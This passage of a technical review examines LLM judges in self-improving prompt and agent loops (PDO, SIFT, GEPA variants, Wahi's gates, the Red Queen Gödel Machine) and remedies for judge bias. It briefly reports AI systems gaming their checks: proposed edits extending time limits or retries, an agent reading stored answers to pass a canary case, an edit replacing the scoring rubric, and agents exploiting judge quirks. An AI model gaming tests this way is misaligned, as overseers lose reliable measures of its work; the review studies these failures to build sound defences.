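2. The optimizer finds the prompts that could still have the highest Copeland score. For each, it draws a plausible win rate against every rival from the results so far, and selects the prompt that wins the most pairings in this draw.
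3. It draws again to choose an opponent from the rivals that the selected prompt has not clearly beaten, and picks the one with the highest drawn chance of winning.
4. The two prompts fight 25 duels. If their answers to a question differ, the judge picks the one it thinks is correct. If the answers agree, it picks the better reasoning. The order of the answers is random.
5. After rounds 10 and 20, ten new variants of the three leading prompts replace the ten lowest-ranked prompts.

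After 30 rounds, the optimizer returns the prompt with the highest Copeland score.

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and averaged ten runs per task. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers. PDO had the best score on 13 tasks in a comparison with SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no added prompt. Accuracy rose from 76.6 percent without a prompt to 94.2 percent on Web of Lies, which asks who is telling the truth, but by only half a point on a test of formal logic.

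PDO failed in two different ways on the three tasks where it did not come first. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues also selected the prompt from each of the same pools that was most accurate on questions with known answers. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with Web of Lies for comparison.

| Task | No added prompt | Chosen by the judge | Chosen with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
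| Geometric (naming a shape from drawing code) | 43.4 | 59.8 | 71.2 |
| Logical-7 (ordering seven objects) | 73.9 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Salient (finding translation errors) | 69.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Web of Lies | 76.6 | 94.2 | 97.9 |

On Logical-7 and Salient, even selection using known answers found no prompt that did better than using no prompt, so the main problem was the pool of candidate prompts, not the judge. On Geometric, the pool contained much better prompts than the one the judge chose.

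Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and compared the LLM judge with an oracle that always picks the more accurate prompt. With the oracle, the best prompt reached the top by round 4. With the LLM judge, the leading prompt stayed around rank 6 to 8 by true accuracy on Geometric, approached rank 2.5 on Web of Lies, and reached rank 2 on Tracking-7, which involves following seven objects through a series of swaps.

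A rank of 6 to 8 is better than a random choice, which would average 10.5. The oracle is an unfair standard because it knows each prompt's overall accuracy. Even a judge that recognised every correct answer would favour the weaker prompt on questions that only that prompt got right. Random errors should matter less as duels accumulate, but the leader on Geometric did not improve. This suggests that some of the judge's errors were consistent, although prompts of similar accuracy would also take many duels to separate.

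Judgments were much more accurate with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge than with Llama 3.3. When two prompts gave different answers on Geometric, Llama picked the correct one 59 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while Claude did so 87 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 89 to 98 percent on Tracking-7 and from 85 to 99 percent on Web of Lies. With Claude as the judge, PDO overtook SPO on Geometric at every budget tested.

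### Does the pool beat the greedy loop?

Wu and colleagues argue that SPO is brittle because it discards the loser after each comparison, so one wrong verdict can eliminate a good prompt. In their tests, SPO ended up less accurate than using no added prompt on at least eight of the 16 tasks. Six of these drops in accuracy were under 2 points, and the other two were 3.6 points (Salient) and 6.4 points (tracking three objects).

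Wu and colleagues' results don't all fit this explanation. On Geometric, where the judge was least reliable, SPO beat PDO by 65.0 to 59.8 percent. But PDO scored 67.2 percent on the same task in a separate test of its mutation step, apparently with similar settings, so it is unclear which method is better there. Wu and colleagues were also comparing SPO with their own method, PDO.

On open-ended questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, the prompts PDO chose beat both SPO's prompts and the median prompt in PDO's own pool. The comparison with the median separates selection from prompt writing, because a judge choosing at random should have picked prompts that were about average.

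The LLM that had guided the search also scored these answers against reference answers, so PDO's advantage could have come from exploiting that model's quirks. To check this, Wu and colleagues had four other models rescore ten prompts from each method on one type of question. PDO stayed ahead under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Human raters also checked 20 examples on which the two methods' scores differed, and agreed with the original judge's preference 87 percent of the time on average. These results make it less likely that PDO's advantage came from exploiting one model's quirks, but different models can share quirks.

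### SIFT: ranking rewritten coding agents

SIFT searches a growing tree of coding agents. A model rewrites an existing agent's code, the new agent must pass a quick test of a few tasks, and the judge then compares it with up to ten leading agents. Fu and colleagues fit all the verdicts to a Bradley-Terry ranking. If an agent's place is r in this ranking and s in the ranking by measured accuracy, and the search has already developed it v times, the probability of developing it next is proportional to

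e^(−r − s) / (1 + v)

If agent A ranks first and agent B second in both the judge's ranking and the accuracy ranking, which is based on tests on 50 tasks, the search is at first e² (about 7.4) times as likely to develop A as B. Once it has developed A six times and B not at all, it is almost equally likely to develop either. The judge therefore guides the search but cannot eliminate an agent. SIFT returns the agent with the best measured score.

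The main results are on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The table shows the percentage of exercises that the final agent solved.

| Model inside the agent | Starting agent | SIFT without a judge | SIFT with a weaker judge | SIFT with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2 | 29.8 | 31.6 (GPT-5-mini) | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.0 | Not reported | 31.1 (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 32.0 |

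With o3-mini, the search gained 20.9 points with the judge and 15.6 without it, so the judge appears to have added 5.3 points, or 12 exercises. Three repeat runs with the judge scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, all above the 29.8 percent without it. But the 29.8 percent comes from a single run, and the 225 exercises include the 50 used during the search.

The judge also helped only when combined with exploration. When Fu and colleagues removed the term that discourages developing the same agent repeatedly, the score fell to 30.1 percent, about the same as without a judge.

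In one case, the judge ranked an agent above its more complex descendant, although both solved 44 percent of the search tasks. The simpler agent had gained a tool for running tests and a one-line instruction to use it after editing. The descendant added a much larger tool for analysing tests. The simpler agent also did slightly better on the full benchmark (35.6 against 33.8 percent).

### When the judge's favourite beat the highest score

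The strongest evidence for using a judge comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long tasks that agents do in a computer terminal. Fu and colleagues ran one search with GPT-5.4 as judge and one without a judge, then tested the selected agents three times on the full benchmark.

| Agent | Score on the 50 search tasks | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 (29.2%) |
| Judge's favourite | 18 | 32.7 (36.7%) |
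| Highest search score, same search | 19 | 25.0 (28.1%) |
| Highest search score, search without a judge | 19 | 26.0 (29.2%) |

The two agents with the highest search scores did no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark, which is an example of the winner's curse. The judge avoided it by relying on different evidence, the agents' code. It found that the main addition to the agent with the highest search score, a routine for checking its work, was switched off by default. It also found that this agent's terminal tool opened a new session for every command, although the tool was described as preserving the old one.

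SIFT's algorithm, as written, returns the agent with the highest measured accuracy, which would have been the 28.1 percent agent. The improvement to 36.7 percent requires the judge to also make the final choice.

The judge's advantage was less clear on 60 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Fu and colleagues retested the judge's two favourites and the two highest-scoring agents from a search without a judge. The published averages include the original search scores, which helped select the two agents from the search without a judge. Without those scores, the judge's favourites average 51.4 percent and the other two 46.7 percent, a difference of about three tasks. The better of the other two scored 51.1 percent, about the same as the average for the judge's favourites.

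The judge also ranked its top two agents in the wrong order, citing the risk that the better one might misplace an edit without reporting it. Fu and colleagues observe that the judge generally favours conservative changes over extra machinery. This preference, a judge quirk in the model of the verdict, helped on Polyglot, where the larger tool added nothing, but it could make a search miss useful additions.

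### Did presentation order and judge strength matter?

To test for position bias, Fu and colleagues judged pairs of agents from a Polyglot search in one order and then in both. They measured how well the resulting rankings of 50 agents matched the agents' accuracy using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| What the judge read | One order | Both orders |
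|---|---|---|
| Only the changes to the code | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Complete files | 0.68 | 0.67 |

SIFT judges each pair only once, because judging it again with the order swapped roughly doubled the cost for almost no benefit. Showing the judge complete files helped far more.

The judge may still have had position bias despite this result. The test didn't report how often swapping the order changed the verdict, and errors on close pairs affect a ranking less than they affect a plain loop. With only 50 agents, each correlation is also uncertain by roughly 0.1.

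In a test of judge strength on Terminal-Bench, the weaker judge ranked agents about as well as the stronger one overall but did worse among close rivals. In separate searches, GPT-5.4's rankings and those of the weaker GPT-5 correlated almost equally well with full-benchmark scores across 20 agents (0.72 and 0.71). But within its own top five, GPT-5 ordered only five of the ten pairs correctly, no better than chance, while GPT-5.4 ordered all ten correctly. GPT-5's search still found an agent that scored 34.5 percent, but GPT-5 did not rank it first.

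Each judge ranked the agents from its own search, so GPT-5's top five may have been closer in quality. Its result still matches the earlier findings on close pairs.

### How much do real tests still contribute?

SIFT relies on task results throughout the search, so its success is weak evidence about loops guided by a judge alone. SIFT's strongest judge was also more capable than the models inside the agents. SPO and PDO are closer to self-judgment, since in their main experiments the same model answered the questions and judged the answers.

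*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by modifying GEPA, the prompt optimizer mentioned earlier, which normally uses scores based on known answers. In one version, a pairwise judge decided whether to accept each new prompt, but scores on 12 to 30 validation examples still determined which prompt to develop next. In another version, the judge's verdicts guided both decisions.

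The version that kept the validation scores beat ordinary GEPA in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered four tasks in each of three setups with Qwen3 models. The version without the scores won six, lost five and tied one. With Qwen3-8B, the version without scores raised accuracy on HoVer, a fact-checking task, from 50.0 to 60.0 percent, but on HotpotQA, a question-answering task, it reached only 59.3 percent, compared with GEPA's 77.0 percent.

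Both versions still used known answers at the end, to pick the prompt with the best validation score for the published test results. Liu and colleagues also report that the judge matched or beat GEPA in all 20 of their comparisons, but each comparison uses the best of six judge-guided variants. With six attempts, one could beat GEPA by luck even if none were better on average.

### Do these results contradict the gloomier predictions?

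The results are evidence against the prediction that inconsistent judges generally make a loop's performance worse. SPO's average score rose on its original benchmarks, PDO did better than using no added prompt in most tasks, and agents found using SIFT's judge beat both the starting agent and those with the highest search scores. PDO and SPO randomize the order of the candidates, which should prevent the worst effects of position bias.

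Scores can nevertheless rise under a poor judge if the model proposing changes is good enough. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model writes several separate improvements to the same agent, inspects the code and combines the compatible parts, without ever picking a winner. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs properly. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this raised the agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, close to the 86.7 and 88.3 percent of two systems that test their candidates on real tasks. The model still judges which parts to keep, but the result shows that large gains don't require a reliable ranking of versions.

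Other results support the predictions. In a text-annotation project, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used SPO to revise the instructions for assigning categories, without any expert labels, and the revised instructions did worse than the originals. The categories in such projects depend on distinctions that experts themselves have to debate, so a model may be unable to tell which version of the instructions is better. PDO's failure on Geometric has a similar cause. A loop can also exploit its tests instead of its judge. During SIFT's Polyglot searches, Fu and colleagues had to block proposed edits that extended time limits or allowed more retries.

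The runs were too short to reveal slow drift or circling. SPO ran for 10 or 20 turns, and SIFT ran for about 30 expansions spread over many branches. PDO created new variants only twice, so every prompt was within two generations of the initial pool. By comparison, one lap took about 830 turns in the earlier example of a noisy loop moving around a disc.

None of the three systems' papers reports how often the verdicts formed cycles. SPO's records, like those of any plain loop, can't reveal cycles. PDO and SIFT record wins between many pairs, but PDO reduces them to Copeland scores and SIFT to a single Bradley-Terry strength per agent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength may hide trade-offs, such as an edit that helps with long debugging tasks but hurts simple syntax repairs. Such trade-offs can produce stable cycles, so these successes show only that any cycles did not prevent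 the gains, not that cycles were rare.

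## Which repairs work, and what do they leave unsolved?

Position bias is the easiest error to repair. Judging each pair in both orders cancels most of it but doubles the number of judge calls. Using more questions reduces random error, and comparing each new version with several earlier ones can expose cycles. None of these repairs removes the judge's other quirks, which only outside evidence such as human ratings can correct.

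### Randomizing or reversing the order

Randomizing the order of the two answers requires no extra judgments and cancels position bias over many questions, although the bias still adds noise to each verdict. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments but balances the bias within each pair.

The simplest way to combine the two verdicts is to count a disagreement as a tie and keep the incumbent. With the earlier judge, whose position term is 1.0, a challenger that is better than the incumbent by 0.4 in log-odds wins in both orders 28 percent of the time, and one that is worse by 0.4 does so 13 percent of the time. With a single verdict in a random order, the figures are 58 and 42 percent. Requiring two wins therefore filters out more harmful edits, but it also rejects most of the helpful ones.

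Counting disagreements as ties wastes information if developers can see the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The more likely verdict changes with the order, but the average probability of 0.65 still favours A. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Llama-3.1-8B could choose either of two answers or declare a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7 percent when the researchers combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1 percent when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. A tie earned half a point, the average score for a random guess, so the gain came from information about the answers rather than from having fewer ties.

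Averaging probabilities works less well when the bias is strong. This is why Xu and colleagues found that averaging made GPT-4-Turbo more transitive than a random order did, but did not do so for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the earlier example, where A is better than B by 1.0 in log-odds and the position term is 4.0, A's average probability of winning is only 52 percent. Two near-ties like this and a clear win are enough to break transitivity, whereas decisive verdicts in a random order break it only when they form a cycle.

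Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem. In the same example, the log-odds in A's favour are 5 and −3, which average to 1, or a 73 percent chance of winning. Cai and colleagues similarly estimate the position term and subtract it. They show that order-averaged probabilities generally do not fit a single Bradley-Terry scale, even if the judge's preferences without position bias do. Log-odds are hard to measure when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they often are after a judge has reasoned in writing.

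Judging each pair again with the order swapped matters less when developers rank many clearly different candidates, as in SIFT's test with coding agents, than when a loop acts on one close comparison at a time.

### Comparing with more than one rival

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models in a round robin, where every model meets every other one, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They compared both this ranking and AlpacaEval's, which is based on a single fixed opponent, with one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ.

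| Ranking method | Spearman correlation with the human ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| One fixed opponent, corrected for length | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

Adding opponents through a round robin fixed four or five pairs, while correcting for the judge's preference for long answers fixed 17 or 18. This comparison may favour the length correction, because the human ranking the researchers used also corrects for style.

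Adding a twentieth model to a round robin of 19 takes 30,590 judgments, because the new model must play all 19 others on 805 instructions in both orders. Comparing it with one fixed opponent takes only 1,610. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a Swiss-style tournament that works like a binary search. The new model plays a mid-ranked opponent, then a stronger or weaker one depending on the result, and so on. For 20 models, this takes five opponents and 8,050 judgments. Without length correction, it matched the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin.

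However, a binary search skips opponents by assuming that a model that beats a middling rival would also beat weaker ones, and cycles violate this assumption. The assumption did little harm here because GPT-4-Turbo's averaged verdicts on the 20 models contained no outright cycle. Successive versions in a loop are closer in strength, so a Swiss-style tournament might place them less reliably.

A loop that keeps a pool of versions also has to choose one of them, and common ranking methods can disagree about which. Suppose A wins 55 percent of its comparisons with B and with C, while B wins 95 percent against C. A has the highest Copeland score because it beats both rivals. But when all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks candidates by average win rate, so it puts B (70 percent) ahead of A (55 percent), only because B beats C by so much. If C is a version that nobody would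 keep, this margin shouldn't matter. The Copeland score, however, treats A's narrow wins as certain, though a few unlucky verdicts could reverse them.

Neither method's final ranking shows whether the judgments contained a cycle. To find cycles, developers need to keep the table of pairwise win rates and check it for triples in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The safeguard that adds the least computation is to keep the starting version and test each challenger against it as well as against the incumbent. In the earlier example of three approved edits, the first edit, from (6,6,6) to (7,7,2), beats the start, but the second, (8,3,3), beats the start only on accuracy and so loses to it. Testing against the start would have rejected the second edit and stopped the decline. The loop would still hold (7,7,2), whose total is 2 points lower than the start's, because the judge prefers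 that version to the start.

The same test can take a long time to detect slow circling. In the disc example, the starting version beats the current one only from the 19th accepted edit onward. Testing against versions from several points in the loop's history doesn't detect the circling any sooner, because until then no earlier version is more than half a turn behind the current one.

### Scoring versions one at a time

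Stored pointwise scores cannot form a cycle, but they produce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, each judge scored answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, and the researchers used its most likely score. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35 percent.

Developers can break these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. On the tied pairs, the average favoured the better answer 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama. With a 99-point scale alone, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20 percent of pairs.

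Whether scoring or comparing answers is more accurate depends on the judge. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared two answers (90.5 percent) than when it scored them separately (88.0 percent), but Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scores (79.3 percent, against at most 76.8 percent with comparisons). Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current judges.

A stored score is also comparable with a new one only if the judge's standards haven't changed. Earlier sections described scores that shifted with the wording, the software around the judge and the conversation visible to the judge. Rescoring the incumbent at each turn avoids relying on old scores, but each rescoring could give it a low score by chance.

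### Training the judge on consistent verdicts

Yu and colleagues try to make the judge itself more transitive by cleaning its training data. Their method, ELSPR, starts from a large model's verdicts on many answers to the same question. Where the verdicts on a group of answers are non-transitive, it ranks those answers by number of wins and discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking. This filtering removes about 20 percent of the data.

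Yu and colleagues then trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, once on the full data and once on the cleaned data. With the cleaned data, the share of answers in non-transitive groups fell from 64.3 to 50.5 percent. The share was 68.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, the larger model whose verdicts the small judge was trained on. Agreement with human judgments rose by only 0.6 points.

The small gain in agreement is unsurprising, since the method discards verdicts based only on the large model's other verdicts. If that model always ranks confident answers higher, the cleaning does not remove this bias, and the trained judge learns a more consistent version of it.

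### More verdicts, wordings and judges

Having the judge compare two versions again on the same question reduces only the noise from randomness in its verdicts. Comparing them on a new question also reduces the noise from which questions the loop sampled, so it is usually a better use of a judge call, although both versions must then answer the new question.

Requiring a margin of victory has had mixed results. Stricter rules beat greedy acceptance in the SAGE experiments but not in Hu and Tang's complete runs. A margin is probably most useful late in a run, when most proposals are harmful and large gains are rare.

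Using several judges reduces errors that differ between them. The usual method is to average their probabilities, but *Who can we trust?* points out that this treats every judge as equally reliable. Its alternative, BT-σ, adds a value σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that judge k prefers x to y = (s(x) − s(y)) / σₖ

The higher a judge's σ, the less its verdicts depend on differences in strength and the closer they are to random. The method estimates the strengths and σ values together from the comparisons, without human labels, and it ranked texts more accurately than plain averaging.

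BT-σ cannot detect a bias that most of the judges share. If six of eight judges favour long answers, long answers will get inflated fitted strengths, and the other two judges will look unreliable.

Shared quirks also limit what averaging can achieve. Take the earlier loop with four challengers per turn, in which quality, quirks and noise have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, and suppose it averages five judges with independent noise:

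| Judges | Share of quirk variance common to all judges | Gain in quality per turn | Gain in shared quirks per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Half | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Five | Half | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| Five | None | 0.73 | 0 |

Averaging judgments removes errors that slow both the improvement in quality and the exploitation of quirks the judges share, so it speeds up both. In Zhou's experiment, training against one judge also misled judges from other model families, which suggests that models share quirks.

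Likewise, averaging over several wordings of the judge's prompt reduces preferences that appear under only one wording but leaves those that appear under all of them.

### Adding human labels

A small number of human comparisons can correct some of the errors that judges share. Cai and colleagues combine many LLM verdicts with a few human ones and derive when this beats using the human verdicts alone. If developers estimate the strength of each of N candidates from n human comparisons, the expected excess error in predicting human preferences is about (N − 1)/(2n). If they instead accept the judges' common scale and use the human data only to set how strongly to rely on it, the error is about 1/(2n) + Δ, where Δ measures how badly the judges' scale fits human preferences.

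With 20 candidates and 100 human comparisons, the error is 0.095 without the LLM judges and 0.005 + Δ with them, where Δ is the misfit. Relying on the judges is therefore better if Δ is below 0.09. With 1,000 human comparisons, Δ must be below 0.009, because the misfit does not shrink as the human data grow. Cai and colleagues therefore let the weight on the LLM verdicts vary with the data.

The analysis assumes a fixed set of candidates, but a self-improvement loop keeps producing new ones and retains those the judge picks, so Δ may grow during a run. If it does, developers would have to collect new human comparisons on recent versions.

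### Tests and checks that overrule the judge

A held-out test shows whether an improvement carries over to new questions, but it does not expose the judge's quirks if the same judge marks it. An edit that fills every explanation with words the judge scores highly would raise the held-out score too. Developers therefore need tests with known answers, human ratings, or at least a separate judge that takes no part in selecting versions. They also have to keep the results out of the loop, because a test used to choose versions becomes another selection set.

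Wahi argues that an LLM judge should advise a loop and that mechanical rules should have the final say. In his system, each proposed edit to an agent's prompt passes through three gates:

1. Software limits the number of changes and new examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still asks for the required output format.
2. An LLM reviewer checks whether the edit is general, clear and workable. It cannot approve an edit that the software has rejected.
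3. The software applies the edit, reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

The system also includes "canary" cases, which no honest agent can pass because their reference answers are absurd. To pass one, the agent had to report a full stop as a fatal contract violation. An agent with a perfect score has therefore probably found the stored answers.

Wahi logged 13 interventions in roughly fifty rounds of editing.

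| Reason | Count | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | The LLM reviewer had approved all six, and one pass rate fell from 88.9 to 33.3 percent |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 | The proposer's own instructions allowed more examples than the software did |
| The edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 | Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop accepted this edit and a person caught it |
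| The agent passed a canary case | 1 | It had read stored answers |

Ten of the 13 look like clear successes. Of the other three, two were rejections for extra examples that came from mismatched rules, and one was a placeholder edit with two conflicting accounts. Six of the ten came from rerunning the tests, which suggests that measuring an edit's result matters more than reviewing its text. Some of those six could be due to chance, since most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

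The gates use little compute. On a suite of 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens in total for diagnosis and for writing and reviewing an edit, while running the tests used about 45 million. The software's text checks used almost no compute.

These gates are weaker against a judge's quirks. An LLM judge marks several of Wahi's test suites, so the final gate would keep an edit that pleases that judge without improving the agent. Wahi also lists judge errors for which he has no mechanical remedy. In one, the judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. His best evidence that improvements generalise, by his account, is the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. There were only 19 held-out cases, so the second figure is a net gain of two cases.

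### Replacing the judge during a search

A fixed judge gives a loop time to learn its weaknesses, while a loop that edits its own judge may choose a more lenient one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a search that improves agents and judges together without letting the agents' scores decide which judge to use. The search follows three rules:

1. It runs in periods and freezes the judge within each one, so that every agent in a period faces the same standard.
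2. It develops rival judges at the same time and tests them on a fixed set of items with human or objective labels. A rival takes over at the end of a period only if it scores higher than the current judge on those items.
3. When it replaces a judge, it erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps scores from other sources, such as program tests.

The search compares judges by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values their results make plausible. A judge that was right on 9 of 10 items gets about 0.64, while one with 85 of 100 gets 0.78. A few lucky results are therefore unlikely to let a rival replace the current judge.

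Unless old scores are erased when the judge is replaced, they keep favouring the agents that the old judge rated highly. When the researchers replaced a judge but kept the scores, the new ranking of agents correlated with the old one at 0.90 or higher. When they erased the scores, the correlation settled well below 1. To limit rescoring, the search makes each period between judge replacements longer than the last and rescores an old agent only when it returns to that agent. If the number of evaluations doubles between replacements, rescoring adds at most twice the search's evaluation budget.

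The baseline in the following table is a similar search with fixed evaluation.

| Task | Fixed evaluation | Red Queen Gödel Machine | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | Program tests on held-out tasks |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | 69.9% | 71.7% | Program tests on held-out tasks |
| Writing scientific papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four LLM reviewers |
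| Writing mathematical proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three LLM graders |

The DeepSWE result is the strongest because no LLM judge decided it. Both searches used program tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine added a code reviewer that improved during the search. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, scored 68.8 percent in a standard setup. The gain on Polyglot was much smaller, but the search used fewer tokens than the baseline.

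The other two results depend more on the choice of judges. Iacob and colleagues used no human reviewers, and one of the four AI reviewers that assessed the papers came from their own search. Without that reviewer, the best writer's acceptance rate is 1.7 times the baseline's instead of 1.86 times. That writer also came from a search that used five times as many tokens, although another writer reached a 38.8 percent acceptance rate with nearly the same token use as the baseline.

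In the proof task, the winner depends on which graders are included. With the full panel, the Red Queen prover scored 4.33 and a system designed by people scored 4.07. Without the grader that had developed alongside the Red Queen prover, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.4 on each full-panel score, but the reversal shows why the final report should rely on graders that played no part in the search.

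Iacob and colleagues also tried to remove a bias toward machine-written papers, which the baseline's reviewer accepted 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In later periods, the search also rewarded reviewers for rejecting the machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of machine-written papers and 32 percent of human-written ones. However, real reviewers had accepted half of the human-written papers, so the new reviewer was too strict overall. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that a reviewer is fair unless the two groups of papers are equally good.

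Agents can still exploit the frozen judge until the period ends, and a replacement corrects only the faults that the labelled items reveal. Human decisions on existing papers may not cover the tricks that a paper-writing agent discovers.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (October 2026) proved that no automatic gate, including a perfect LLM judge, can accept every improvement and reject every other change for all possible agents. A gate here is any program that reads the current agent and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and accepts or rejects the replacement.

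The proof takes a current agent that always fails a task and constructs a replacement that makes the gate's decision wrong either way. The replacement runs the gate on itself, which is possible because a program can contain its own description. It then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a change that brings no improvement or blocks a real improvement.

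A gate can easily meet either guarantee alone, by rejecting every change so that it never accepts a bad one, or by accepting every change so that it never misses a good one. Randomness does not help, since Moser and colleagues show that no randomized gate can keep its chance of error to at most one third on every pair of agents. Hiding the gate's code makes the contradictory replacement harder to find, but it still exists.

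The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that ordinary loops will fail. It also does not cover gates that consult a person. If developers limit the running time of each test and the number of proposals, a gate can check every proposal and make no mistakes about the score measured within those limits. But that score may differ from true quality.

Moser and colleagues give an example in which an agent's measured score rises while its ability falls. The agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task for it to count, but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, its score is 5, but it can solve only five tasks. Every update passed a gate that measured the score under the time limit perfectly. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal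 the loss.

### A protocol for one acceptance decision

The following protocol combines these repairs for a judge that reads answers from two versions. Its error rates are calculated from the model of the verdict, not measured.

1. Run mechanical checks on the challenger, such as whether its output has the right format and whether the edit changes any test settings. This takes no judge calls.
2. Have the incumbent and the challenger answer 100 fresh questions, and judge each pair of answers in both orders with fixed wording. This takes 200 calls.
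3. Count the questions on which one version won in both orders, and call this number m. Continue only if the challenger won more of them than the incumbent by over 1.65√m.
4. Compare the challenger in the same way with the starting version and with one version from the middle of the run. Reject the challenger if it loses to either by that margin. This takes 400 calls.
5. Test the challenger on tasks with known answers or human ratings, and reject it if it does clearly worse than the incumbent. This takes no judge calls. Keep another set of such tasks for the final report.

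With a position term of 1.0, about 40 of the 100 questions give the same winner in both orders, and the challenger must win about 11 more of these than it loses. A challenger that is better by 0.4 in log-odds passes the third step about 80 percent of the time. An equally good one passes about 5 percent of the time, and one that is worse by 0.4 almost never does. These figures assume that the quality gap is the same on every question and that the verdicts are independent.

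A rejected challenger usually takes 200 judge calls and an accepted one takes 600. If one in ten reaches the fourth step, the average is 240 calls per challenger, compared with four in Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization. If the judge reads source code, there are no questions to sample, so the second step would need only a few calls in each order, and the loop would depend much more on the tests in the fifth step.
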